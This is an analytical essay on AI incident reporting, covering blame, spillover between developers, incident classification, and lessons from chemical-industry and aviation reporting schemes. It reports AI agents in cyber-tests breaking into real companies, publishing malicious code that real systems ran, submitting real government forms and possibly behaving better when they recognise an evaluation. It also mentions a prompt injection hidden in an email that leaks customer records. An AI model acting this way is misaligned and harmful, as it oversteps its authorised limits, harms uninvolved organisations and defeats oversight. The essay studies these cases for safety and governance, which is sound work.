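| A person | 4.39 | 4.45 |

The numbers are participants' average ratings of how likely another algorithm or person was to make the same mistakes. Describing the algorithms as varied removed most of the gap, and a general dislike of algorithms would not explain that effect. But the researchers had more or less told participants that one algorithm was a poor guide to another. A developer would probably be less persuasive if it advertised that other developers' failures were a poor guide to its own systems.

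Longoni and colleagues also compared algorithms with brands. Participants thought a failure was more likely to be repeated by another algorithm (5.14) than by another brand (4.21), apparently because they blamed people for the brand's failure. How journalists and companies describe an AI incident could therefore affect whose reputation suffers. "An AI agent escaped" invites suspicion of all agents, while "OpenAI ignored an alarm" invites suspicion of OpenAI. Both would be fair descriptions of the summer's events, but OpenAI's rivals have an obvious reason to prefer the second.

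Moral judgements of one AI also spread to others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked 720 people to read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human. Those who read that it had deliberately downloaded malicious software at work, to have an excuse for falling behind, thought worse of it and of similar assistants in general than those who read that it had followed normal procedure. People judged the individual chatbot more harshly than the individual human, but the damage to the wider group did not differ significantly between the two. In a second study, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants rated both "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The AI's misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs in general, but the human's misconduct did not lower opinions of humans in general.

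Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, though it may be partly sensible. Most people have met thousands of humans, so they learn almost nothing new about people in general from one dishonest office worker. They have far less experience of AI systems, and the leading systems resemble each other more than people do.

The type of failure probably matters too. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) argues that when an AI fails at something easy for humans, people take the failure as strong evidence of how well it performs overall. Almost anyone would know not to send the police a made-up tip about a murder. By this reasoning, the Philadelphia case could damage trust in AI more than a sophisticated break-in that few people could have carried out.

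None of these experiments involved a choice between competing AI companies. They are good evidence that distrust spreads, but we can't use them to estimate how many of OpenAI's customers would move to Anthropic after a breach.

### Helping rivals or standing apart

A developer that expects to suffer from its rivals' failures can help them avoid failing, or it can persuade the public that it is different. If it persuades the public, it may have less reason to help its rivals.

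Suppose a developer would lose 15 through general distrust of AI and 15 through new rules if a rival had a failure, but would gain customers worth 10, for a net loss of 20. Warning the rival would cut the chance of this failure from 20 to 10 percent, so the warning is worth a tenth of that loss, or 2, to the developer. The developer then runs a campaign explaining why its own models are safer. A rival's failure would now make the public distrust it less than before and bring it more of the rival's customers, but new rules would still apply to everyone.

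| | Loss from distrust | Loss from new rules | Gain in customers | Net loss | Value of sending the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 15 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| After the campaign | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 0.5 |

If the warning costs 1 to send, the developer sends it before the campaign but not after, even if the campaign is truthful. If the campaign worked so well that the gain in customers exceeded both losses, the developer would benefit from its rival's failure. New rules still give the developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety, because advertising cannot exempt it from a law that covers the whole industry.

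A developer also ignores the benefit of its warning to everyone else. Suppose five firms would each lose 20 from a failure at a sixth, and a warning from one of them would cut the chance of that failure by 10 percentage points. The warning is worth 10 to the five firms together but only 2 to the sender, so if it costs 3 to send, nobody would send it. A firm may send it anyway if it is so large that it bears much of the damage to the industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) suggests that Du Pont was in this position among chemical companies and could justify paying for improvements that others would enjoy for free. OpenAI or Google might make a similar calculation about AI.

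Anthropic used both strategies in July 2026, when it urged other laboratories to search their records but also contrasted its own incidents with OpenAI's. Such comparisons can look worse later, as Anthropic's did when its fourth break-in became known.

### How Responsible Care protected reputations

Developers could instead try to protect their shared reputation through a common programme, as chemical companies did with Responsible Care. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that people didn't distinguish between companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Responsible Care required members to follow more than 100 management practices, but members chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement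 to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. A board member of the industry's association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 American plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. The companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and dirtier than comparable companies that stayed out. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests more slowly.

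The slower improvement is uncertain, because it is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members were improving too. King and Lenox also measured pollution, although accidents would be a closer parallel to break-ins by AI agents. Still, there is no sign that membership made companies cleaner.

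Yet Barnett and King found that the programme did protect the industry's share prices. Before it began, an accident at a member of the trade association lowered other firms' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member did. Afterwards that difference disappeared. Members were no better protected from other firms' accidents than non-members were, so the programme seems to have worked by limiting the damage each member's accidents did to other firms.

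Barnett and King credit better communication. Members held thousands of plant tours and told local officials about the risks, while the association spent millions on advertising. People who already know what can go wrong at a plant learn less from an accident there, so they have less reason to think worse of other plants. Such communication needn't be deceptive, and a town is better off knowing what its chemical plant might release. But Barnett and King did not measure how much each company communicated, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

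King and Lenox are more suspicious and describe how a programme without penalties can act as a "smoke screen". Poor performers have the most to gain from looking like everyone else, so they are keen to join. They can then adopt the codes on paper and avoid the expense of following them. If the public has become less worried, poor performers are also under less pressure to improve.

AI developers could easily repeat this. Suppose they all promised regular reports on misbehaving models, but each decided how hard to search and which cases to publish. The public might get used to calm accounts of agents leaving their test environments, and the next break-in would then do less harm to the industry's reputation even if containment had not improved.

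### What audits and expulsion could change

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. They contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's programme, which a government regulator backed. An auditor who could inspect developers' records would make it harder for them to join for appearances alone. Barnett and King add that membership can become a credible sign of quality if poor performers find it too expensive to join, an outside auditor checks compliance, and customers can reward the firms that pass. A hospital could then buy its AI agents only from members.

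Responsible Care was moving towards outside verification by the time King and Lenox published, and Barnett and King report that new leaders later disciplined some members. Neither study covers enough of the later period to show whether members then improved.

Expulsion has drawbacks. Competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another, and strict enforcement may discourage firms from joining. An expelled developer can still damage everyone's reputation, and the remaining members would no longer receive its warnings, a serious loss in a group of six. Smaller penalties might be more useful, such as publishing a critical audit or temporarily cutting off a member's access to the others' reports.

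Good audits could discourage sharing by helping customers reliably tell safe developers from unsafe ones. A safe developer would then suffer less from its rivals' failures and have less reason to warn them. The programme could counter this by having auditors check whether each member passes on its warnings, so that a developer would have to help its rivals to keep its good standing.

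## How incidents are classified and who is blamed

How much a failure hurts a developer depends partly on how people classify it and whom they blame. In August 2026, after Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company during a test, one public database listed the event twice, once as involving changes to the victim's systems and once as causing no damage. Meta blamed its contractor, while security specialists blamed weak controls. A developer that reports a failure can't be sure which version others will accept.

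### Three definitions

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event involving an AI system in which harm occurred, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026). The AI Incident Database uses a broader definition that includes "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). One example of a near harm event is Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

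Under the October 2026 guidance from three American agencies, an event can be a control incident without causing harm. The guidance defines a control incident by what the agent did to its operator's limits, and Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The guidance also separates control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company causes both. The guidance classifies near misses separately, whereas the AI Incident Database counts them as incidents.

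One case Anthropic disclosed in October shows how much the choice of definition matters. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

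It's hard to find harm here, so this looks like a hazard under the OECD's definition, unless wasting officials' time counts as disruption. An editor at the AI Incident Database could accept it as a near harm. Hoefer thinks it closely resembles a control incident. The guidance supports this, since its examples include unauthorised communications with outsiders, according to National Law Review.

| Case | OECD | AI Incident Database | October 2026 guidance | Cybersecurity incident? |
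|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model submits real visa forms by mistake | Probably a hazard | Incident, if an editor sees a near harm | Control incident | No |
| An agent breaks into a real company during a test | Incident | Incident | Control incident | Yes |
| Hidden text in an email makes an office agent leak customer records | Incident | Incident | Not a control incident | Yes |

The leak in the last row falls outside the guidance's definition because the agencies treat an attacker's orders as instructions. In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. The exclusion makes sense for engineers, since a model that is fooled needs a different fix from one that ignores its limits. But customers whose records leaked would be just as badly off either way.

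The break-ins during tests are also harder to classify than the table suggests. Anthropic's prompts told Claude to break into a machine and set no limits on where it could look, so one could argue that Claude was following instructions. The agencies would probably disagree, because their definition also covers implicit limits. Their examples also include exploiting a weakness created by human error, so an internet connection left open by accident does not excuse the break-ins.

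### Counting the same events

Even people who agree on a definition can count differently. Anthropic reported three incidents in July, one for each organisation affected. They took place in six test runs, four of which attacked the same company. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. If each of those systems counts as a separate victim, the total is at least 17.

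A widely used model can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, a problem Paeth and colleagues call "multiplicity". The database's editors therefore proposed grouping near-identical events as "variants" of one incident. Without such a rule, a developer that publishes every run will look worse than one that publishes a single summary. The Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, but put the true number at more than 80, based on a personal tally of company reports and documented cases. The article doesn't explain how repeated runs were counted in that tally, so the gap may reflect a different counting method as well as missing cases.

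### One break-in, three entries

Meta's statement gave few details. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes Meta as saying that a misconfiguration by its contractor, Irregular, had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". The model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. The Information's sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered the other company's internal environment, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*.

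The OECD's monitor produced two entries from this and similar coverage, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing*. The AI Incident Database combined three news reports into one entry, listed under *Muse Spark 1.1*.

| | OECD, "Exploits Security Flaw" | OECD, "Causes Security Breach" | AI Incident Database |
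|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the victim | Modified systems | No damage | Full account not confirmed |
| Type of harm | Economic or property | Reputational | Not given |
| What was misconfigured | Irregular's test | The AI model | The test environment |
| Model | Muse Spark 1.1 | Not named | Muse Spark 1.1, not confirmed by Meta |
| Label | Incident | Incident | Incident |

The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's automated summaries and labels as its official views. The entry with no damage doesn't fit the OECD's own definition, since an event without harm should be classed as a hazard. It also misplaces the fault by describing the model as misconfigured. Anyone counting entries would record two incidents, one harming property and the other a reputation. A single pair can't show how common such duplicates are, but this was a prominent case, and obscure ones might get even less attention.

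The AI Incident Database's entry is more careful, but it is dated 5 August, the day Meta confirmed the break-in. The break-in happened earlier, so a chart of incidents by month would put it in the wrong month. The entry lists Meta as the model's developer and deployer, and Irregular as another deployer, without specifying how much each contributed.

The database's founders expected disputes like this. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains that they collected several reports of each incident because people often disagree about how to describe an incident fairly. They left incidents untitled because companies and non-profit groups would have struggled to agree on titles. The Meta entry now has a title, which includes the word "Reportedly". *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that matches new reports to existing incidents.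 That could reduce duplicates, but someone would still have to decide whether Meta's model had damaged anything.

### Why trained editors disagree

Human editors are not always consistent either. Paeth and colleagues, several of whom work on the AI Incident Database, reviewed more than 750 of its incidents and two schemes for classifying them. One scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts incidents by harm. Its designers kept revising their definitions and examples, which reduced disagreement between annotators but did not end it. Paeth and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement partly to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. They don't report how often annotators disagreed, so we can't tell whether the problem affects a few entries or many.

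Some events are hard to classify even for well-trained editors. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. It's also unclear when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care.

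In other cases nobody can recover the facts, because the system's logs were poor or someone destroyed them. To call an AI system the cause, an editor must also judge whether the harm would have happened without it, which may be impossible to know. Paeth and colleagues expect these gaps to remain even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

The other scheme, which classifies technical causes, deals with uncertainty better. Annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential", quote the passage they based the label on, and give their reasons. A later editor can then upgrade or reject a label without starting again.

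### Who caused the summer's break-ins

Anthropic's explanation changed within about a month. On 30 July, it described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model during a test). On 31 August, it blamed "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". By then it was also discussing the UK AI Security Institute's case, which may explain part of the change. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in September Anthropic described its models' reasoning as biased and their conduct as reckless.

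The companies also gave different explanations for the open internet connection. Meta attributed it to Irregular, while Anthropic attributed it to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Irregular said Meta's case was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed and involved no sophisticated attack.

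In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) observes that this fits poorly with Anthropic's account of the "extensive lengths" to which Claude went. Claude needed an email account to publish its malicious package. The account seemed to require a phone number, so Claude tried to get money to buy a number before finding another email provider. Martin also reports that OpenAI had acknowledged a similar break-in during one of Irregular's tests, and that Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected.

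Outside specialists tended to care less about what the models had believed. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* quotes Diana Kelley of Noma Security as saying, "Don't rely on intent, rely on controls." After Meta's confirmation, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) joked that Google needed to catch up on accidentally attacking other companies, though Google's model had already done so.

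These explanations are compatible. The break-ins depended on an open connection, a false statement in the prompt that there was none, a model that kept going and a lack of effective monitoring. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented the harm or cut it short. Other developers would benefit from knowing which change would do most to prevent the next case.

There is good evidence that the test environment mattered. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review but found no case as serious as the four already known, all of which occurred in tests built by the same contractor. One of the four also shows how a badly designed task can contribute. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to quit. The test setup didn't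 allow that, so the model looked for another way to finish and attacked a stranger's machine.

But the test environment can't explain everything. In the UK institute's tests, staff had deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet, so its access was not a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent, which is too high to dismiss as a fluke. The models in Irregular's tests also behaved differently from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on, while a newer research model stopped.

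Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. A better test would recreate the tasks in a sealed copy of the internet and change one thing at a time. Researchers could tell the model the truth about its connection, list the systems it must not touch, or substitute another model. If a clear list nearly eliminated the attacks for every model, researchers should focus mostly on the prompt. If some models still attacked, they should focus mostly on how those models were trained. Each version would need many runs, since the same model can act differently under similar conditions.

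Even then, a model might behave well because it recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

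To decide whether the developer or the contractor was at fault, an investigator would need the contract, the network settings and the messages in which the companies discussed internet access. Anthropic included none of these in its July account. Rerunning the models would not settle the question. The case for blaming poor oversight is already strong, because Anthropic admitted that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and its January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

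### How people divide blame

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a November 2026 experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each person read two of four stories in which generative AI contributed to an accident, such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business data, and divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36 percent gave the AI some fault in at least one story. People's general views on whether AI has feelings or can plan had little relation to whether they blamed it.

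The participants then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, so they had to divide the blame again without it. Three people who had given identical answers about the leaked manuscript responded quite differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
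| One increased everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved blame to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, part of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user once the AI was excluded. On a stricter measure, which ignores proportional increases, the figure was 27 percent. Some of this shift may be people changing their minds, since no comparison group answered twice with the AI still included. The result should still worry victims, such as the companies that Anthropic's models got into through weak passwords. If a report presents the model as the culprit, part of the blame could later fall on the companies it hacked.

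In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had British and American participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts, and varied who had made the harmful decision. Participants then rated the blame of the AI and its user separately from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the accounts | 47 | 87 |
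| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

Blame seems to have depended on who chose the hacking, since it barely changed when the AI also chose the goal. People were still harsher on humans. With the roles reversed, a person who chose to hack after an AI had asked for money received an average blame rating of about 94. The summer's break-ins fall somewhere between the first two rows, because the testers asked for hacking, but not of real companies.

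Another version of the story added the AI's developer. Participants considered the developer an important cause whether it had ignored a warning from its own safety tests or never run them. This comparison is imperfect because the user's instructions also differed between the two stories, but it suggests that a developer may not escape blame by choosing not to look for failures. Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user as a cause but barely affected their ratings of the AI.

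More technical detail also reduced the blame placed on the user. When the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. An incident report that lists every component could similarly reduce the blame placed on the people it names.

Neither experiment compared experts with the public, and Carro and Lagnado did not report British and American answers separately. Earlier findings also vary with the situation. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones, and another in which people blamed the automated driver less when it and a human were driving as a team and both made mistakes. It would be risky to use these findings to predict how, for example, a Japanese regulator would judge an American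 developer.

### Reporting facts without settling fault

A dispute over the cause of an incident can stop everyone involved from reporting it. Suppose a developer and its contractor both know of a failure. Publicity would do them 10 units of harm in total, divided according to blame, and whichever of them reports the failure gains 3 units in goodwill and useful advice. If everyone can see that the contractor is 80 percent to blame, the developer loses only 2 units from publicity, so it reports the failure. If the cause is disputed and each expects half the blame, each expects to lose 5 units, so neither reports.

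Disputes don't always have this effect. A company that expects its partner to accuse it might report first so that its own version is heard. But it would have a reason to slant its account, and a company that wants to be fair may wait until it knows the cause. Anthropic's change of explanation shows the risk of explaining an incident too early.

A common form could help by collecting facts first and treating causes as provisional. Participants at a May 2026 workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for common report formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one guide for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse and malfunction. The summer's break-ins would fall under both, so the guides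 would need to share a form or at least a case number.

For the Meta case, the factual part might have looked like this in August:

| Item | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model had internet access | Known | Meta and Irregular |
| It exploited a flaw in another company's service | Known | Meta |
| The model was Muse Spark 1.1 | Unconfirmed | The Information's sources |
| It altered the other company's systems | Unconfirmed | The Information's sources |
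| The connection was open because of Irregular's error | Provisional cause | Meta |
| Who should have noticed | Left out | – |

With a form like this, the OECD could have made one entry instead of two and left the question of damage open. Meta could have filed the form on the first day without accepting or assigning responsibility, and Irregular could have added its own account of the cause. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts about reporting attacks on AI agents and warn that there may be no single truth about what happened. They recommend recording every step the agent took, including its use of tools and memory, so that others can examine the evidence.

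No form can entirely prevent readers from assigning blame, because they will draw conclusions from whichever facts it includes, as they did when Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into parts. Calling something a "control incident" also requires judging that the agent's action was uninstructed, which a developer and its contractor may dispute. A form could avoid that dispute by requiring the exact prompt and a list of the systems the agent was allowed to access, and leaving the classification to whoever receives the report.

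## How voluntary reporting schemes lose and regain participants

People who expect blame for what they report may stop reporting, and each one who stops can give others a reason to stop too. This is a trust cascade, and it can also work in reverse, when one participant's return leads the others to return. Aviation offers the best evidence of how reporting collapses and recovers, because pilots and air traffic controllers have reported their own mistakes for decades.

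### How one withdrawal spreads

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must do something before the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts a riot, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and eventually everyone is rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first rioter would stay alone, even though the crowd's average threshold would barely change.

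Firms in an exchange also have thresholds, the minimum number of others that must share before they will. In the repeated game described earlier, a firm that weighted the next period at 0.8 would, before the public failure, have shared only if at least four others did. Suppose six firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. While all six share, each has five partners, so none wants to leave. Then the firm with a threshold of 0 withdraws for its own reasons, such as a lawsuit.

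| Step | Firm that leaves | Thresholds of the firms still sharing | Partners each of them has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threshold 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Threshold 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Threshold 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Threshold 3 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Threshold 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Threshold 1 | None | – |

The effect of a withdrawal depends heavily on which firm leaves first. If the firm with a threshold of 3 had withdrawn, those with thresholds of 5 and 4 would have followed, and the other three would have stayed. If the firm with a threshold of 5 had withdrawn instead, no others would have followed. Losing its most committed member would therefore do this exchange the most damage.

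If the six firms need at least 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 partners to keep sharing, the first firm's withdrawal doesn't cause any other to leave, because the remaining five still have four partners each. This group is more trusting on average than the earlier one, with a mean threshold of about 1.8 instead of 2.5, but trust alone doesn't explain why the other firms stay. A group with thresholds of 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3 also averages 2.5, and it survives the same withdrawal. The spread of thresholds matters as much as the average, because in the earlier group every departure leaves another firm one partner short.

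The fragile group is easy to restart, however. If the firm with a threshold of 0 returns, the firm with a threshold of 1 follows, and so on until all six are back. In the group with five thresholds of 3, a firm that returns alone attracts no others. Three others would have to return at the same time, which the firms could arrange by signing a joint agreement.

A public failure might also raise everyone's threshold. If each threshold in the group of 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 goes up by one, the group can still lose one member without anyone else leaving. If each goes up by two, any single withdrawal ends the exchange. These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that all firms are equally valuable and can see who is sharing. Real exchanges are more complicated, as the aviation cases show.

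### American pilots lose their programmes

An Aviation Safety Action Program, or ASAP, lets airline employees report their mistakes without the usual penalties. American Airlines set up the first one in 1994. In most programmes, a committee from the airline, the employees' union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews each report and decides how to fix the problem, such as through extra training. The protection does not cover apparent crimes, drug or alcohol abuse, or deliberate falsification. At the end of 2008, there were nearly 170 programmes at more than 70 operators, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009).

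Pilots at four US airlines lost their voluntary reporting programmes between 2006 and 2008. Levin reported in *Three airlines drop self-reporting safety program*, for USA Today, that Delta's stopped in November 2006 and those at American and Comair in October 2008. The programme at US Airways lapsed late in 2008. In each case the airline and the pilots' union disagreed about when the company could punish a pilot who had reported a mistake. American's union said the airline was using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses, according to NBC DFW. A programme expired every two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it, so a dispute over how a few pilots were treated could end protection for thousands.

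Discipline may not have been the only cause. American's programme ended during contract negotiations, and critics accused both sides of letting bargaining interfere with safety. Comair's pilots also had reason to worry because a court had ordered the release of ASAP reports in a case about a fatal 2006 crash.

It isn't clear how much safety information the airlines lost. Their pilots could no longer file protected ASAP reports but could still use a separate confidential system run by NASA. Nobody seems to have published a count of the mistakes that went unreported.

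Delta, its pilots' union and the FAA agreed to restore the programme on 28 January 2009, about 26 months after it stopped. They modelled the new version on an existing programme at Northwest Airlines, according to Delta Air Lines' *Delta Reinstates Pilot Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009). Delta had merged with Northwest three months earlier, so the negotiators had a practical reason to give both groups of pilots similar terms. American restored its programme on 27 March, after about five months. In *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009), William Voss, president of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, called it "the last big program" to return. The FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had publicly urged the airlines and unions to settle.

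Three airlines lost their programmes within a few months, but this was probably not a cascade. Imitation may have played a part at Comair, which belonged to Delta and whose pilots had the same union as Delta's, but most of the industry did not follow. A pilot had little reason to care whether another airline still had a programme, because the protection depended on how the pilot's own employer treated people who reported. In the model's terms, most of these programmes had a threshold close to 0.

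People in the industry disagreed about the renewal rule. Voss thought it made the programmes too fragile, and Billy Nolen, American's manager of flight safety, said the problems probably wouldn't have come up without it. Rory Kay, the safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted to keep some form of renewal because new managers and union officials have to earn trust again. Kay has a point. Abolishing the deadline would have kept the programmes formally open, but pilots could still have chosen not to use them.

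Regulators can also lose confidence in a scheme. The audit behind the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) began when an FAA inspector complained that an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) had accepted a case involving a fatal accident. Officials who have to approve a programme may withdraw their support if it protects reporters too much, just as reporters leave if it protects them too little.

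### Dutch controllers after a prosecution

On 10 December 1998, in fog at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, a Delta Boeing 767 was accelerating for take-off when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and stopped in time. A trainee controller had cleared the take-off, believing the 747 had already crossed. An assistant without a ground radar screen had misjudged the tow truck's position, and the labels on a new panel of buttons were ambiguous. The trainee's coach was also supervising the rest of the tower. The controllers' employer, Air Traffic Control the Netherlands (LVNL), made 23 recommendations, all about how it had organised the work, according to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022).

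About two years later, a prosecutor charged all three with endangering aircraft. The yearly figures come from the *Safety Evolution Guide*, in which CANSO, the international association of air traffic control organisations, describes LVNL's practices.

| Year | Stage of the case | Reported incidents caused by air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Charges, around the end of the year | 45 |
| 2001 | First trial: trainee and coach fined, assistant acquitted | 36 |
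| 2002 | Appeal: all three guilty, but no punishment | 26 |
| 2003 | – | 27 |
| 2004 | – | 45 |

Reports fell by 42 percent from 2000 to 2002. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, put the fall at 50 percent, as Moxon reported in Flight International. The higher figure may be rounded or may refer to a different set of reports. At the symposium described in the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024), LVNL's safety manager, Job Brüggen, recalled controllers refusing to report their own serious incidents. One objection was, "I'm not stupid, I'm not going to write myself a ticket."

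The remaining reports were also less useful. According to CANSO, controllers reported only "comfortable" incidents and cooperated less with investigations. The yearly count therefore understates the damage, because it counts incomplete reports the same as full ones.

Reports were back at their old level two years after the appeal verdict. Dutch law did not protect reporters until 2006, so legal immunity can't explain the recovery. LVNL and the airline KLM had spent years talking to prosecutors, police and members of parliament, but made little progress until LVNL went to the press. Politicians then took an interest, and a special committee brought everyone together. Controllers may have become less afraid because people were discussing the problem, or because no further prosecutions followed. Schiphol also began using a fifth runway in these years, which created new hazards and might have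 given controllers more to report.

The prosecutor, Astrid Nienhuis, brought the case because she believed LVNL was trying to keep the police and courts out altogether. She wanted it to take responsibility so that prosecutors would eventually have nothing to do. LVNL replied that she should have prosecuted the organisation, since it had trained the staff, installed the buttons and designed the procedure. Given what the investigators found, LVNL's objection is more persuasive. But her concern was serious, because a safety organisation that expects nobody outside to examine its mistakes needs a lot of trust from others.

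The two sides later found a way to work together. LVNL now tells the prosecutor directly about serious incidents and follows up with its findings. Four times a year, prosecutors and people from the industry discuss real cases to decide which might involve gross negligence. LVNL (2024) reports that there had been no prosecutions in commercial aviation for more than ten years.

LVNL describes its experience as one of the few documented cases of a prosecution reducing reports to an air traffic control organisation. Most of the evidence comes from LVNL, which was campaigning for legal protection. The case is reasonably convincing, but it doesn't support a precise forecast. The Flight Safety Foundation and others have estimated that about 98 percent of voluntarily disclosed safety information would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. The Dutch controllers faced both and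 still filed more than half as many reports as before, although one test case is less frightening than routine prosecution would be.

### Two airlines that kept their reports

Pilots in the same country seem to have reacted differently. In *What Is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code*, Houtman (2009), a former Dutch aviation police officer who had moved to air traffic control, examined how criminal investigations affect reporting. Two Dutch airlines had had accidents that led to judicial investigations, and in one case a court sentenced the pilots. Both airlines told Houtman that incident reports had not fallen after the accident or during the legal proceedings.

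Of these cases, this is the closest to a reporting scheme surviving a scandal, but the evidence is ambiguous. One airline supplied figures that showed a dip in 2003, which it could not link to the investigation. It had also run a campaign to encourage reporting, which it admitted could have hidden a fall. Because reporting did not collapse, the case cannot show how long recovery takes.

Houtman suggests that controllers see many different colleagues during a shift, while a pilot spends the whole shift with the same one. Fear and anger might therefore spread faster in a control tower. In the threshold model, controllers would have a better idea of how many others had stopped reporting. Houtman did not test this explanation. Another possibility is that an aircraft's recorders capture many of a pilot's mistakes anyway, so pilots have less to gain by staying silent. Houtman's interviewees did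 say that pilots and controllers report the incidents that recordings would reveal.

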